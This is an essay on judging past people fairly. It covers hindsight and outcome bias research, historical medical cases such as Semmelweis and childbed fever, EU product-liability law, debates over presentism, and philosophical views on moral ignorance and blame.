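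Fischhoff asked five groups of students to estimate the chances of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. He did not tell one group the result. He told each of the other four that a different outcome had happened, so three of them got a false result. Students who were not told the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, and those told that the British had won gave them 57%. He repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome more likely if they had been told it happened, by an average of 11 percentage points.

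They also read the evidence differently. Those who thought the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats.

It can be right to raise the estimate after learning the outcome. Fischhoff imagines someone who has seen four such wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If that person learns of another Gurkha victory, their estimate should rise above 50%. So he ran two more experiments in which the outcome should have made no difference. Some students had to answer as they would have done without knowing the result, and others had to guess the answers of students who did not know it. Knowing the result still raised their estimates by about nine points on average in each experiment. The students overestimated both what they would have foreseen and what other people had foreseen.

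Later attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested what people imagine they would have foreseen. With 890 participants, they found a clear effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered version with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. The replication record in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failure from 2024.

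An older review, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), had already suggested that the bias is usually small. It combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. People can sometimes correct for the bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants who knew the outcome lowered their average estimate from 59% to 49% when the researchers asked for a judgement made in foresight. The bias is probably real, but the popular belief that nobody can escape it is exaggerated.

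A rise of ten points can matter a great deal in judging someone who failed to prevent a rare accident, though it hardly matters if everyone expected the event anyway. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a city with a new drawbridge. If debris lodged under the bridge in winter, the river might flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost about $1,000,000.

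The students had to use a rule that the American judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the chance of the harm. Here that meant hiring the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was more than 10%. One group attended a planning hearing, presented through slides and a recording, before any flood had happened. A second group attended a trial after a flood, with almost the same evidence. The trial judge told the second group to estimate the probability of a flood from what the city had known when it decided.

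Of the students at the hearing, 24% would have hired the operator, but 58% of those at the trial held the city liable for not hiring one. In a third group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the students to think of other ways events could have gone. These instructions made almost no difference, as 56% of that group found the city liable.

A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous sixty years. If a flood required both high water and something stuck under the bridge, its yearly chance was at most about 8%, and the city was right. The experiment was small, the students did not deliberate as a jury would, and a trial invites blame more than a planning meeting does. But someone judging the dead is in much the same position as the students at the trial, usually without a judge to remind them what the question is.

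### Good decisions that end badly

People can also judge a decision unfairly by its outcome, even if they don't misjudge how likely that outcome was. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox, and later exposed him to smallpox to see whether he would resist it. The boy stayed well, and Jenner became a hero. If the boy had died, many people would now call Jenner reckless, although he would have known the same things when he made the decision.

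*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when one knows what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a man of 55 with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated his doctor's decision to operate on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. The average rating was 0.85 when they were told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they were told the man died.

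The students all had the 8% figure, so they could not have been revising the odds. The operation was also a good choice, because a 92% chance of fifteen more years is worth 13.8 years on average, compared with ten years without it.

Baron and Hershey had only 20 participants in that experiment, but the finding has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people, each of whom read about either a success or a failure. The effect was larger than in the original, and it appeared even among people who said one should ignore the outcome.

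An outcome can still be fair evidence about a decision if the critic does not know what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey note that nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well, and that it is reasonable to suspect bad decisions behind a space shuttle accident. A historian of a lost ship should likewise suspect the owner of bad decisions. But the suspicion should fade as records are found, and if they show that the owner inspected the hull carefully, the wreck is no longer evidence against him.

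### The surgeon who did not boil his saw

Bierson (2020), in *Judgment, Condemnation, and Historical Context*, observes that people would think a doctor today heartless or negligent for not sterilising instruments between amputations, but do not think this of seventeenth-century doctors. They did not know that germs cause disease and had no reason to think that boiling a saw would help, but they had good reason to work quickly.

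The Dutch lens grinder Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described germs in 1676. But Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) point out in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* that for almost two hundred years doctors took germs for a product of disease rather than its cause. Knowing about germs would therefore not have given a surgeon a reason to boil his instruments.

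The surgeon would have been unlikely to discover the benefit of boiling his saw by trying it. If half of his amputees died and boiling the saw would have cut this to 40%, he would have needed nearly 400 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At ten amputations a year, that would have taken him more than 75 years. He would also have had to pick boiling out of hundreds of other things he might have tried, and a clean saw would have helped much less if he then put his unwashed fingers in the wound.

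The surgeon's belief that his saw was clean enough was false, but it was neither unreasonable nor his fault. That does not excuse everything he did. In 1537 the French army surgeon Ambroise Paré ran out of the boiling oil that surgeons poured into gunshot wounds, so he dressed the remaining wounds with egg yolk, rose oil and turpentine. The next morning he found that those men were in much less pain. He published this in 1545. A surgeon still using boiling oil in 1650 could have read about a better treatment and tried it on his next patient.

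### The doctors who rejected Semmelweis

The case of Ignaz Semmelweis is harder to judge. He was a Hungarian doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. According to *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis*, a medical biography, the death rate among mothers was three times as high in the doctors' clinic as in the midwives' clinic. Most of those who died had childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. The day of the week determined which clinic admitted a woman, so the two clinics had similar patients.

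In 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after someone cut his finger during an autopsy. His body showed the same changes as those of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying matter from corpses to women in labour, and at the end of May he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Most European doctors rejected his explanation, and people often put this down to plain stupidity.

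There were good reasons for doubt when the first report appeared in December 1847. Without any washing, the monthly death rate in the doctors' clinic had ranged from 0.74% to 22.55% in 1841. It had stayed below 4% in the first three months of 1847, before the washing began, and averaged 3.04% over the next seven months with chlorine. The report hid this by comparing an 18% rate from the worst recent weeks with a rate of 2.45% afterwards.

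Deaths had also risen again in the autumn. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) reports that doctors examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb at the start of their rounds, and eleven of the next twelve women they examined caught the fever. Semmelweis realised that the living could also be a source of infection, and made the doctors wash between patients. Even so, a reader of the first report could reasonably have thought the method promising but unproven.

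By 1850 the evidence was much better. Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who had visited the clinic, published its yearly figures in 1849. Childbed fever had killed between 238 and 521 women a year from 1840 to 1846, but only 45 in 1848. An editorial in a Paris medical journal replied that the drop might have some other cause, because epidemics of the disease were known to come and go. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, had the same objection, and Kadar and Croft think it was the main reason doctors rejected the theory.

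The principle is sound, since one thing can follow another without being caused by it. But the rate had fluctuated from month to month, and nobody could point to another year like 1848. Semmelweis's tables show that deaths in the midwives' clinic had also fallen, from nearly 3% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848, so something besides chlorine was probably helping both clinics. A shared cause cannot explain why the gap between them closed, with the doctors' clinic at 1.27% in 1848, slightly below the midwives'. Wieger also reported that when the hospital once swapped the two clinics' wards, the higher death rate moved with the doctors.

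Some critics questioned the mechanism. Professor Levy of Copenhagen doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a fingernail could kill anyone. Charles Meigs, a leading American obstetrician, asked why a contagion would harm only women who were pregnant or had just given birth, according to the article *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*. These were fair questions, but the critics already had the means to answer them. Doctors knew that a scratch with a little smallpox matter could pass on smallpox. Kolletschka had died of what looked like the same disease, and he had a wound, as women do after giving birth.

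Semmelweis also made his case badly. He published no full account until 1861, and he insisted that decaying matter caused every case. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, the philosopher Tulodziecki (2013) argues that he was not the excellent reasoner people have assumed, so it is not very puzzling that others were unconvinced. Kadar and Croft dispute her account of how his theory developed. Either way, his figures could show that washing worked even if his theory was wrong.

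Someone could therefore reasonably have doubted the theory in 1850 and still washed their hands. Suppose a sceptic gave only a 5% chance that washing would keep the death rate at 1.3% instead of 7%. With 3,556 births a year, as in the doctors' clinic in 1848, success would save about 200 women a year, so the expected saving was about ten. Washing required only some chlorinated lime and a few minutes at a basin. Lynøe and colleagues say that many doctors adopted the washing while rejecting the explanation.

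The case for blame is strongest against those who prevented others from finding out the facts. In 1848 Josef Skoda, a professor who supported Semmelweis, persuaded the medical faculty to appoint a commission to examine the results. Klein protested, the ministry intervened and the commission never began its work. Women who had given birth before reaching hospital seldom caught the fever, but when Semmelweis asked for data on them, the authorities refused.

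Klein had reasons not to want an inquiry, because if Semmelweis was right, Klein's doctors had killed thousands of women and midwives were safer than doctors. Gustav Michaelis, who ran the maternity hospital in Kiel, accepted the theory, and by most accounts he killed himself in 1848 out of guilt over a cousin he thought he had infected. But a motive doesn't prove that an objection is dishonest. The editorial writer in Paris made the same objection as Klein and had no clinic in Vienna to protect.

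### A test for past factual mistakes

These cases suggest four questions to ask before calling a past belief unreasonable or blaming someone for it:

1. What evidence existed, and could this person have got it?
2. Had anyone already proposed the better answer, with reasons?
3. What would it have cost to check, compared with what was at stake?
4. Did the person have a motive not to look?

The question of who had proposed the answer needs care, because after a disaster someone can usually find a warning. Fischhoff cites Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor and wrote that a signal looks perfectly clear after the event but is obscure before it. If a navy receives five hundred warnings in a year and one of them is true, an officer who ignores that one may be behaving sensibly. Doctors in 1847 had also heard childbed fever blamed on injured modesty, cosmic influences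 and terror at the bell of the priest who visited the dying. Semmelweis's theory deserved more attention than these because it came with figures.

The effort needed to check a belief matters because nobody can check everything. In 1753 James Lind, a Scottish naval doctor, published a trial on twelve sailors with scurvy. He gave each pair of men one of six treatments, and the two who ate citrus fruit recovered within about a week. Two men were too few to prove that lemons cure scurvy but enough to justify giving lemons to a few more crews. The navy took more than forty years to adopt citrus.

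| Mistake | Evidence within reach | Better answer proposed | Cost of checking | Motive not to look | Fair criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon not boiling a saw, 1650 | None | No | Longer than a career | None | False |
| Surgeon using boiling oil, 1650 | Paré's account | Yes | Low | Pride, perhaps | False and unreasonable |
| Navy not testing citrus, 1760 | Two cured sailors | Yes | Moderate | Little | To blame for not testing |
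| Doctor abroad doubting handwashing, 1847 | A few uneven months | Yes | Low | Some | False, but reasonable if he tried it |
| Klein blocking the inquiry, 1848 | His own clinic's records | Yes | Low | Strong | To blame for not looking |

Hindsight can still mislead anyone who uses the test. Kamin and Rachlinski note that some earlier researchers had reduced the bias by making people write down reasons why events might have gone otherwise, which works better than asking them to keep the possibility in mind. A historian can do the same by listing all the evidence for the wrong conclusion that appears in documents written before the result was known. For Semmelweis's critics, that list would include the low death rates of early 1847, which are easy to leave out now.

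### What a manufacturer could have known

Courts have to make these judgements when someone sues over an accident. American negligence law asks what the defendant knew or should have known before the injury. Judges disagree about whether the injury itself is evidence of carelessness, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises their approach as scattershot.

European law on defective products is stricter, and it defines the excuse of ignorance more exactly. Under a 1985 directive, manufacturers in the European Union must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. They can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A 2024 directive keeps this defence and replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.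 If a manufacturer still controls a product after selling it, for instance by updating its software, the new directive also makes it answer for defects that people could have discovered while that control lasted.

The defence depends on the state of knowledge, not on what a particular company knew. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the industry's usual practice. Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court as advocate general, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about it.

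Under this rule, a saw maker in 1650 would not have been liable, but a hospital supplier who ignored Wieger's figures in 1850 probably would have been, even if most professors agreed with him.

Finland and Luxembourg never allowed the defence, and the 2024 directive lets countries keep such exceptions. Their position makes sense because compensating someone is different from accepting blame. A company that could not have known of a defect has done nothing wrong, but it may still be fairer for the company to bear the loss than the injured customer. Historians don't award damages, so they have no similar reason to hold people responsible for what nobody could have known.

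Tesauro also thought that a single isolated opinion that a product might be defective would defeat the defence, even if every other scientist disagreed. That may be a fair rule for a company that chooses to sell a product and can insure itself, but it would be a harsh way to judge the geologists of 1950. They had rejected Alfred Wegener's 1912 theory that continents move, partly because nobody could explain what would move them.

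## Judging past people by present moral standards

Nobody thinks the geologists of 1950 were bad people for believing that continents don't move. It is harder to excuse people who kept slaves or burned heretics. Some of them may have acted from *moral ignorance*, meaning that they knew the relevant facts but did not know that what they were doing was wrong. A slaveholder knew that the people he had bought could suffer and wanted to go home, whereas a surgeon in 1650 did not know that his dirty saw could infect his patients.

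Anyone who condemns the slaveholder is likely to hear the word "presentism". Historians and philosophers use it for several activities, some of which are much easier to defend than others. Suppose a historian is writing about the witch trials at Pendle in Lancashire, after which ten people went to the gallows in 1612. She might do any of these things:

- choose the subject because of a present concern, such as the way false accusations spread online;
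- use later concepts, and write about "misogyny" or "mass hysteria", which nobody in the courtroom had heard of;
- tell the story as a march towards the present, in which the trials are an obstacle that reason had to clear away;
- evaluate the trials morally, and say that the judges did a great wrong.

She can do any one of these without the others. For example, she could tell the whole story in the language of 1612 and still call the hangings murder, or tell it in the language of modern psychiatry and blame nobody.

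### What historians object to

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield gave a bad name to history written as a march towards the present. He complained that historians kept writing as if Protestants and Whigs (the English party that sided with Parliament against the crown) had been working all along to produce modern Britain, and he called the result "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". Such histories tend to get the past wrong, because a writer who knows that the Reformation succeeded will find it hard to see why an intelligent person in 1530 might have opposed it, much as Fischhoff's students found it hard to see how the Gurkhas might have won.

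Butterfield also wanted historians to avoid moral judgements, but that needs a separate argument. Lord Acton, who taught at Cambridge a generation earlier, told his students in 1895 to judge people of the past by the rules the students applied to their own lives. A historian could do this without believing that history was moving towards a particular end.

Lynn Hunt, a historian of the French Revolution, attacked presentism in *Perspectives on History*, the magazine of the American Historical Association, in 2002, when she was the association's president. She complained that students and researchers were crowding into the twentieth century, and that they were interpreting earlier periods in modern terms. She thought such interpretation usually leads people to find themselves morally superior, since the Greeks kept slaves and even the philosopher David Hume was a racist. She objected to the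 complacency that comes with these findings, but she did not call them irrelevant or want historians to become relativists. She also noticed that Western readers forgive eunuchs and harems in other people's history more easily than witch-hunting in their own.

James Sweet, a historian of Africa who held the same office twenty years later, worried mainly about historians' choice of topics and concepts. In *Perspectives on History* (2022) he reported that the number of history PhDs on subjects after 1800 rose 18% between 2003 and 2013, while the number on earlier subjects fell 4%. He thought historians were reading every period through present disputes about race, gender and capitalism, and ignoring "the values and mores of people in their own times". One of his examples was a tour of Elmina Castle, a slave-trading fort in Ghana, where the guide told the story for African Americans, though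 fewer than 1% of the captives who passed through Elmina reached North America. Another was the Supreme Court's recent rulings on guns and abortion, for which he thought the majority had picked out only the history that suited it.

The column caused an uproar, and Sweet apologised within two days. His critics mostly defended something other than what he had attacked. Kevin Gannon replied that all history is presentism, because historians choose and arrange their facts in the present. Gangl (2022), in *History Now! On Presentism and a Strange Online Debate in American Historiography*, finds this false if Gannon meant it literally and trivial if he did not. David Bell defended writing about the past to explain how the present came about, which Sweet had not objected to. Joan Scott made the stronger point that a present concern can bring neglected facts to light, since historians long neglected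 women and African Americans, and members of those groups were the first to write their histories. Gangl also notes that Sweet complained about professional historians, but none of his examples was the work of one.

According to Clio and the Contemporary's *What AHA President James Sweet Got Wrong—And Right* (2022), Sweet also misread Hunt. Hunt had described a difficulty that historians can never fully escape, because they write for living readers about what those readers think important. Malcolm Foley, replying in Foley and Satia, *History as Love and The Presentist Trap*, was nevertheless glad that Sweet wrote the column, because it started the conversation Foley wanted.

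Priya Satia, a historian at Stanford, objected in *Perspectives on History*, asking whose values Sweet had in mind when he spoke of people "in their own times". The Indians who rebelled in 1857 described their fury at British racism, so historians have not forced a modern concern with race on the British Empire. Satia argued that the past looks most foreign to those who listen only to the powerful, and that the values of people with less power were sometimes closer to present ones. Someone who wants to judge a slaveholder by the standards of his time therefore has to decide whether those standards include the views of the people who were enslaved.

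David Hull (1979), in *In Defense of Presentism*, argued that historians of science need present knowledge. If Darwin had written that snow is black, a historian would want to know why, but only because she knows that snow was white in his day too. Aristotle was generally a good observer, so if he describes an animal's organs quite wrongly, a historian may suspect he was repeating what someone had told him. She could not suspect this unless she knew what the organs were like. Hull thinks a historian must also know how her readers' ideas differ from Darwin's, or her readers will misread Darwin.

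Hull discussed moral judgement only in a footnote to his defence. He found it odd that historians felt free to condemn Darwin as a racist when they would never mock him for thinking that a mare's first mate could affect her later foals. Hull wrote that, by nineteenth-century standards, Darwin's attitudes to race were as enlightened as his ideas about heredity.

Hull is right that the two cases should be judged the same way, but the verdicts need not be the same. As with Semmelweis's critics, we should ask what evidence was available. Breeding experiments refuted the belief about mares only in the 1890s, after Darwin's death in 1882. But Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, published a detailed attack on the science of racial ranking in 1854. Darwin detested slavery, but he still ranked the races after this better answer was in print.

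David Armitage (2022), in an essay also called *In Defense of Presentism*, thinks most historians oppose presentism without knowing what it is. He distinguishes five things they mean by it, including Whig history, the use of present categories and a narrowing of interest to recent times. He rejects Whig history but defends historians who choose subjects for present reasons, as long as they are frank about it. He also approves of pointing to accidents in the past to make people less sure that present arrangements were inevitable. None of the five meanings is moral evaluation, but he thinks historians who refuse to speak to the present leave others to decide what lessons to draw from the past.

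### "It was a different time"

Outside universities, people who object to judging the past say that it was a different time and that judging the dead by today's morals is unfair. They seldom mention historical method. Winston Churchill is a common example in these arguments. In 2002, BBC viewers voted him the greatest Briton, and his statue stands in Parliament Square. In 1943, while he was prime minister, between 1.5 and 3 million people died in a famine in Bengal, which Britain then ruled.

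Archer and Matheson, in *It was a Different Time*, follow historians who give Churchill a large share of the responsibility for the Bengal famine. He insisted that India go on exporting food, sent supplies meant for Bengal to well-stocked British soldiers and to Europe, and said the Bengalis had brought the famine on themselves by "breeding like rabbits". Other historians put more weight on a cyclone, the loss of Burma's rice to Japan and the failures of Bengal's own government. Archer and Matheson ask what Churchill's defenders could mean if everyone agreed about the facts, and consider three possibilities.

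The defenders might mean that *moral standards* differ by time, so that Churchill's conduct was not wrong in 1943 even if it would be wrong now. The Bengalis hardly shared the standards that permitted it, so defenders would have to rely on those of the English ruling class. Archer and Matheson think this reading also defeats itself:

1. Defenders say it is unfair to judge Churchill by today's standards.
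2. That is a moral judgement about something people are doing today.
3. If moral standards differ by time, it is true only if today's dominant standards support it.
4. But the defenders usually complain that today's dominant opinion is against them.

If they are right about public opinion, their complaint is false by their own theory. They could stop calling the criticism unfair, but that is the complaint most of them make. Some of them reject relativism anyway. The historian Andrew Roberts, who defends Churchill's statue, says that refusing to judge the dead morally would excuse Hitler and Stalin.

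Perhaps they mean that how much we should *blame* someone depends on when that person lived. On this reading, Churchill's conduct was wrong, but we should not blame him, because people of his class and period did not know better. This explains why they talk of unfairness, since it is unfair to blame people for not knowing what they could not have known. It also lets a defender admit, as Roberts does, that Churchill was a racist.

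Archer and Matheson reply that excusing people is different from celebrating them. If a driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, his neighbours should not blame him, but they would not name the road after him. They also doubt that the excuse applies to Churchill, because a prime minister helps to form the opinions that an ordinary person may pick up from others. People who argue about his statue also want to weigh the famine against the defeat of Hitler, which they cannot do by asking only whether the wrongdoing was excusable.

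Archer and Matheson prefer to say that *ideals of admirable people* differ between periods. On their account, people admire someone who lives up to an ideal that they endorse. Some ideals belong to a role, and societies define them differently, so a society that values discipline has a different ideal teacher from one that values creativity. Someone can live up to such an ideal and still do wrong in other ways. A man who pulls a child from a burning house is a heroic rescuer even if he cheats on his taxes, though he would fall short of the ideal of a campaigner for economic justice.

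Churchill's defenders could then admit that his part in the famine was as wrong in 1943 as it would be now, and even that he was to blame for it. They would claim only that the British ideal of a heroic leader in the 1940s allowed for such disregard of colonial subjects. But it is fitting for people today to admire him only if their own ideal is also close enough to that one. So he could have been admirable in the Britain of the 1980s but not be admirable now.

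This reading makes sense of the quarrel. The two sides disagree about whether Churchill's ideals are too far from present ones for him to be honoured with statues and banknotes, and Archer and Matheson think they are. But the reading doesn't settle whose standards count, since Bengalis in 1943 also had ideas about how a good leader behaves in a famine. Archer and Matheson also admit that someone would have to show that British ideals really were so different. It is not enough that many people admired Churchill, because many people admired Hitler and Stalin.

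### Societies too distant to judge

Condemning a Bronze Age chief seems odder than condemning Churchill. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some past societies were too remote for moral judgement to have any point, a view he called the *relativism of distance*. An ordinary relativist says that the chief's customs were right for his society, but Williams thought even this judgement went too far. He compared people who pass judgement on the whole of history to Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices.

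Williams called an outlook a *real option* for a group of people if they could take it up and live by it now without deceiving themselves or losing their hold on reality. The life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone today. Where two outlooks are not real options for each other, he called the confrontation between them notional, and thought that words such as "good" and "wrong" were out of place. He held that living societies are always in real confrontation because they have to deal with one another, so this kind of relativism applies only to the past.

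Miranda Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, argues that Bernard Williams' test, which allows people to judge a society morally only if they could live by its outlook, draws the line in the wrong places. A group of Western liberals could not live by the outlook of a Yemeni village any more than by a samurai's, so the test would stop them judging the village, yet Williams wanted people to be free to criticise other societies of their own day. Nor could they live as Victorians, ashamed to show their ankles and sure that women should not vote. If that puts the Victorians beyond judgement, the test leaves hardly any past society open to judgement.

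Fricker also asks why anyone's ability to convert should matter. Bernard Williams himself pointed out that people who do not practise human sacrifice can recognise it as the deliberate killing of a captive, and that this is enough to horrify them. They can recognise it just as easily in a society that ended three thousand years ago. Williams sometimes gave another reason for not judging the distant past, that we cannot affect it, but we cannot affect last week's events either.

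*Can We Morally Judge the Past?* (2020), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out further objections by the political theorist George Crowder. People who condemn the Holocaust and say "never again" are guiding their own conduct as well as judging the dead. Moral traditions such as Christianity and Buddhism have lasted for many centuries, so few past societies are wholly foreign. The post acknowledges that indignation can hinder understanding. Someone quick to condemn Alexander the Great may never learn why his contemporaries valued glory so highly.

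In *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, Gray (2024) defends Bernard Williams against Fricker's criticisms with a new interpretation of what Williams meant by an "outlook".

### Keeping the judgement and dropping the blame

Fricker suspects that Bernard Williams's real concern was blame. Williams allowed people to call ancient societies unjust, partly because they could do so without asking whose fault it was. He described an uneasy liberal who reasons that if liberalism is correct, everyone in the past who was not a liberal must have been bad or stupid. The liberal finds it foolish to think this of so many people, and so loses confidence in liberalism. Fricker's proposal would let the liberal remain a liberal without blaming people in the past.

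Fricker's example is a schoolmaster who regularly caned boys a few decades ago. He took no pleasure in it, did not deceive himself, and believed, like nearly everyone around him, that it was good discipline. Fricker thinks his conduct was bad, because he was assaulting children, but that it would be wrong to blame him. She thinks blame is inappropriate when someone's position in history or culture prevented them from having the necessary moral thought. She calls this the *relativism of blame*, and it does not require relativism about right and wrong.

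The excuse covers only ignorance that comes from someone's time or culture. A brutal schoolmaster today who cannot see that his brutality is wrong, when everyone around him can, is to blame even if he is sincere. So is a schoolmaster of the earlier period who privately realised that caning was cruel and went on doing it, though he may deserve only a little blame if he would otherwise have lost his job. People today may blame Henry VIII for having Anne Boleyn killed, since the Tudors were familiar with the idea that a king should not kill his wife.

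Fricker describes a response between excusing and blaming, which she calls *moral-epistemic disappointment*. A few years later, the same schoolmaster might complacently ignore critics of caning who are becoming easier to hear. She would not blame him, because he would still be following the routine thinking of his day, but she would think he had shown a failure of imagination. He might come to agree after he retired.

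Her distinction between historical and personal ignorance is not easy to apply. She mentions a teenager who grows up on an estate run by gangs, and leaves open whether the gang is a culture in the relevant sense. If it is, a boy who learned cruelty from the gang has an excuse that a boy who learned it from his father lacks. It is hard to see why, since neither boy chose who taught him.

### Whether moral ignorance excuses

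The American philosopher Gideon Rosen avoids that difficulty by excusing both boys, as long as they have thought about what they are doing as carefully as anyone could expect. In notes he circulated as *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), he separates whether an act was wrong from whether the person who did it is to blame. *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen 2003) then argues that moral ignorance excuses people just as ignorance of fact does.

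Rosen's best-known example is a slaveholder in the ancient Near East. The man knows that his slaves are human beings and thinks it very bad luck to be one of them. But he believes that owning them is permissible, because nobody he has ever met has thought otherwise. He has not been careless or refused to listen to anyone, and he would have needed extraordinary moral vision to work out alone that slavery was wrong. Rosen thinks that the man does a terrible wrong but that it would be unfair to blame him for it.

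The argument behind the example reaches much further than the ancient world:

1. People who do wrong from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if the ignorance comes from some earlier fault, such as refusing to think.
3. If they committed the earlier fault from ignorance too, the same question arises about that.
4. So blame has to begin with something that they did while knowing it was wrong.

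Rosen concludes that observers can seldom be confident that anyone's wrongdoing began in this way, and so should be sceptical about blame in general. Fricker thinks this goes much too far. She notes that Rosen would even excuse President Truman for bombing Hiroshima, on the grounds that Truman honestly weighed the considerations on both sides. Readers who would excuse the ancient slaveholder may not want to excuse every sincere wrongdoer of the last century.

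The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubts that slaveholders were ever as innocent as the one in Rosen's story. She thinks much of what looks like blameless ignorance is *affected ignorance*, choosing not to know what one could and should know. Free men and women in ancient Greece lived comfortably off slavery and so had a motive not to examine it. She also thinks that excusing a whole culture by saying its members could not have seen the truth treats them as less than fully human.

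Many slaveholders were plausibly ignorant on purpose, but this is hard to prove about any one of them, because people can profit from a mistake without having made it deliberately. If a shipowner tells his inspectors not to look below the waterline, someone may remember the order, but a slaveholder who simply never wonders about his slaves leaves no evidence for a historian to find.

Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, accepts that moral ignorance may be genuine but denies that it excuses wrongdoing. She contrasts it with factual ignorance. If Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee because she thinks it is sugar, she may be blameless, since her mistake is no evidence that she cares too little about him. But a slaveholder knows that he is keeping people from their homes and families, and thinks that this is not a strong enough reason to stop. Harman argues that people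 can be to blame for caring too little about what matters, and for the false moral beliefs that go with it, even if they have never mismanaged their thinking.

Harman's view fits how victims usually feel. Slaves would hardly have resented their master less on learning that he thought slavery was fine. Rosen could answer that the master did not choose to grow up where indifference to slaves was normal, and that anyone raised in his place would probably have shared it. That is a strong reason for modesty but less clearly an excuse, because a present-day bigot did not choose his upbringing either, and few people excuse him for that.

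The table gives the verdict that each philosopher's view seems to imply.

| Person | Rosen | Fricker | Moody-Adams | Harman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaveholder who has never heard anyone question slavery | Excused | Excused | To blame if he avoided the question | Probably to blame |
| Slaveholder who has heard a few people call it unjust | Excused if he considered it with care | Disappointing, perhaps | Probably to blame | Probably to blame |
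| Schoolmaster who thinks caning cruel and canes anyway | To blame | To blame, perhaps only a little | To blame | To blame |
| Schoolmaster today who sincerely sees nothing wrong with caning | Excused if he considered it with care | To blame | To blame if he avoided the question | Probably to blame |

A difficulty for both Rosen and Fricker is that, on their views, a schoolmaster who canes pupils though he thinks it cruel deserves more blame than a colleague who never thought about it. Likewise, Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that slavery was unjust and kept his slaves, would deserve more blame than a neighbour who had no opinion on the matter. Jefferson may well have been worse than his neighbour in one respect, since he acted against his conscience. But the neighbour can keep his excuse only by not thinking about slavery, and people with affected ignorance avoid thinking about what they do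 in order to keep such an excuse.

### When people were already objecting

The Book of Genesis describes Noah as blameless among his contemporaries. Arpaly, in *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, points out that the phrase is strange, because "blameless" sounds absolute but "among his contemporaries" makes it relative to a generation so wicked that God sent the flood. Ancient rabbis disagreed about whether Noah would have seemed remarkable in the time of Abraham.

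Comparing people with their contemporaries does not always excuse them. Leo Amery, the minister in charge of India, told Churchill during the war that he "didn't see much difference" between Churchill's outlook and Hitler's. The Viceroy, who governed India for Britain, called Churchill's attitude to India and the Bengal famine "negligent, hostile and contemptuous". Both men belonged to the English ruling class whose standards are supposed to excuse him. Indian politicians were also demanding an inquiry. So judging Churchill harshly over the famine means applying a standard that people around him already held.

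The existence of ancient critics of slavery makes only a limited difference to whether slaveholders of the time were to blame. Aristotle, in the fourth century BCE, mentions people who thought slavery unjust because it rests on force. He replied that some people are slaves by nature. An Athenian who had heard of this dispute could not claim that nobody had questioned slavery. But Rosen would still excuse him if he had weighed both sides honestly, and Fricker would say that the criticism was too unusual to count as routine. The dispute matters more for Moody-Adams, because a man who knows that there is a question can deliberately avoid it.

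The victims' own objections are in one way better evidence than a philosopher's, because nearly everyone who did the wrong must have met them. Every slaveholder knew of slaves who had run away. But people can hate what someone is doing to them without thinking it wrong in general. Burglars object to prison, and many freed slaves in Rome went on to buy slaves of their own. A victim's objection has most force when the only answer to it is that the victim does not count. A judge can give a burglar reasons for his imprisonment that he should be able to follow, even if he dislikes the result, but it is difficult to imagine what justification a slave trader could have given a kidnapped child.

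Fricker asks how many schoolboys would have to tell a master that he has no right to beat them before he ought to think again. She thinks there is no set number, and that each case requires judgement about the historical details. In 1911 pupils in dozens of British towns went on strike, and their demands included an end to caning. Parliament did not ban caning in state schools until 1986. A master in the 1960s may never have heard of the strikes, but the objection to caning was much older than he probably supposed.

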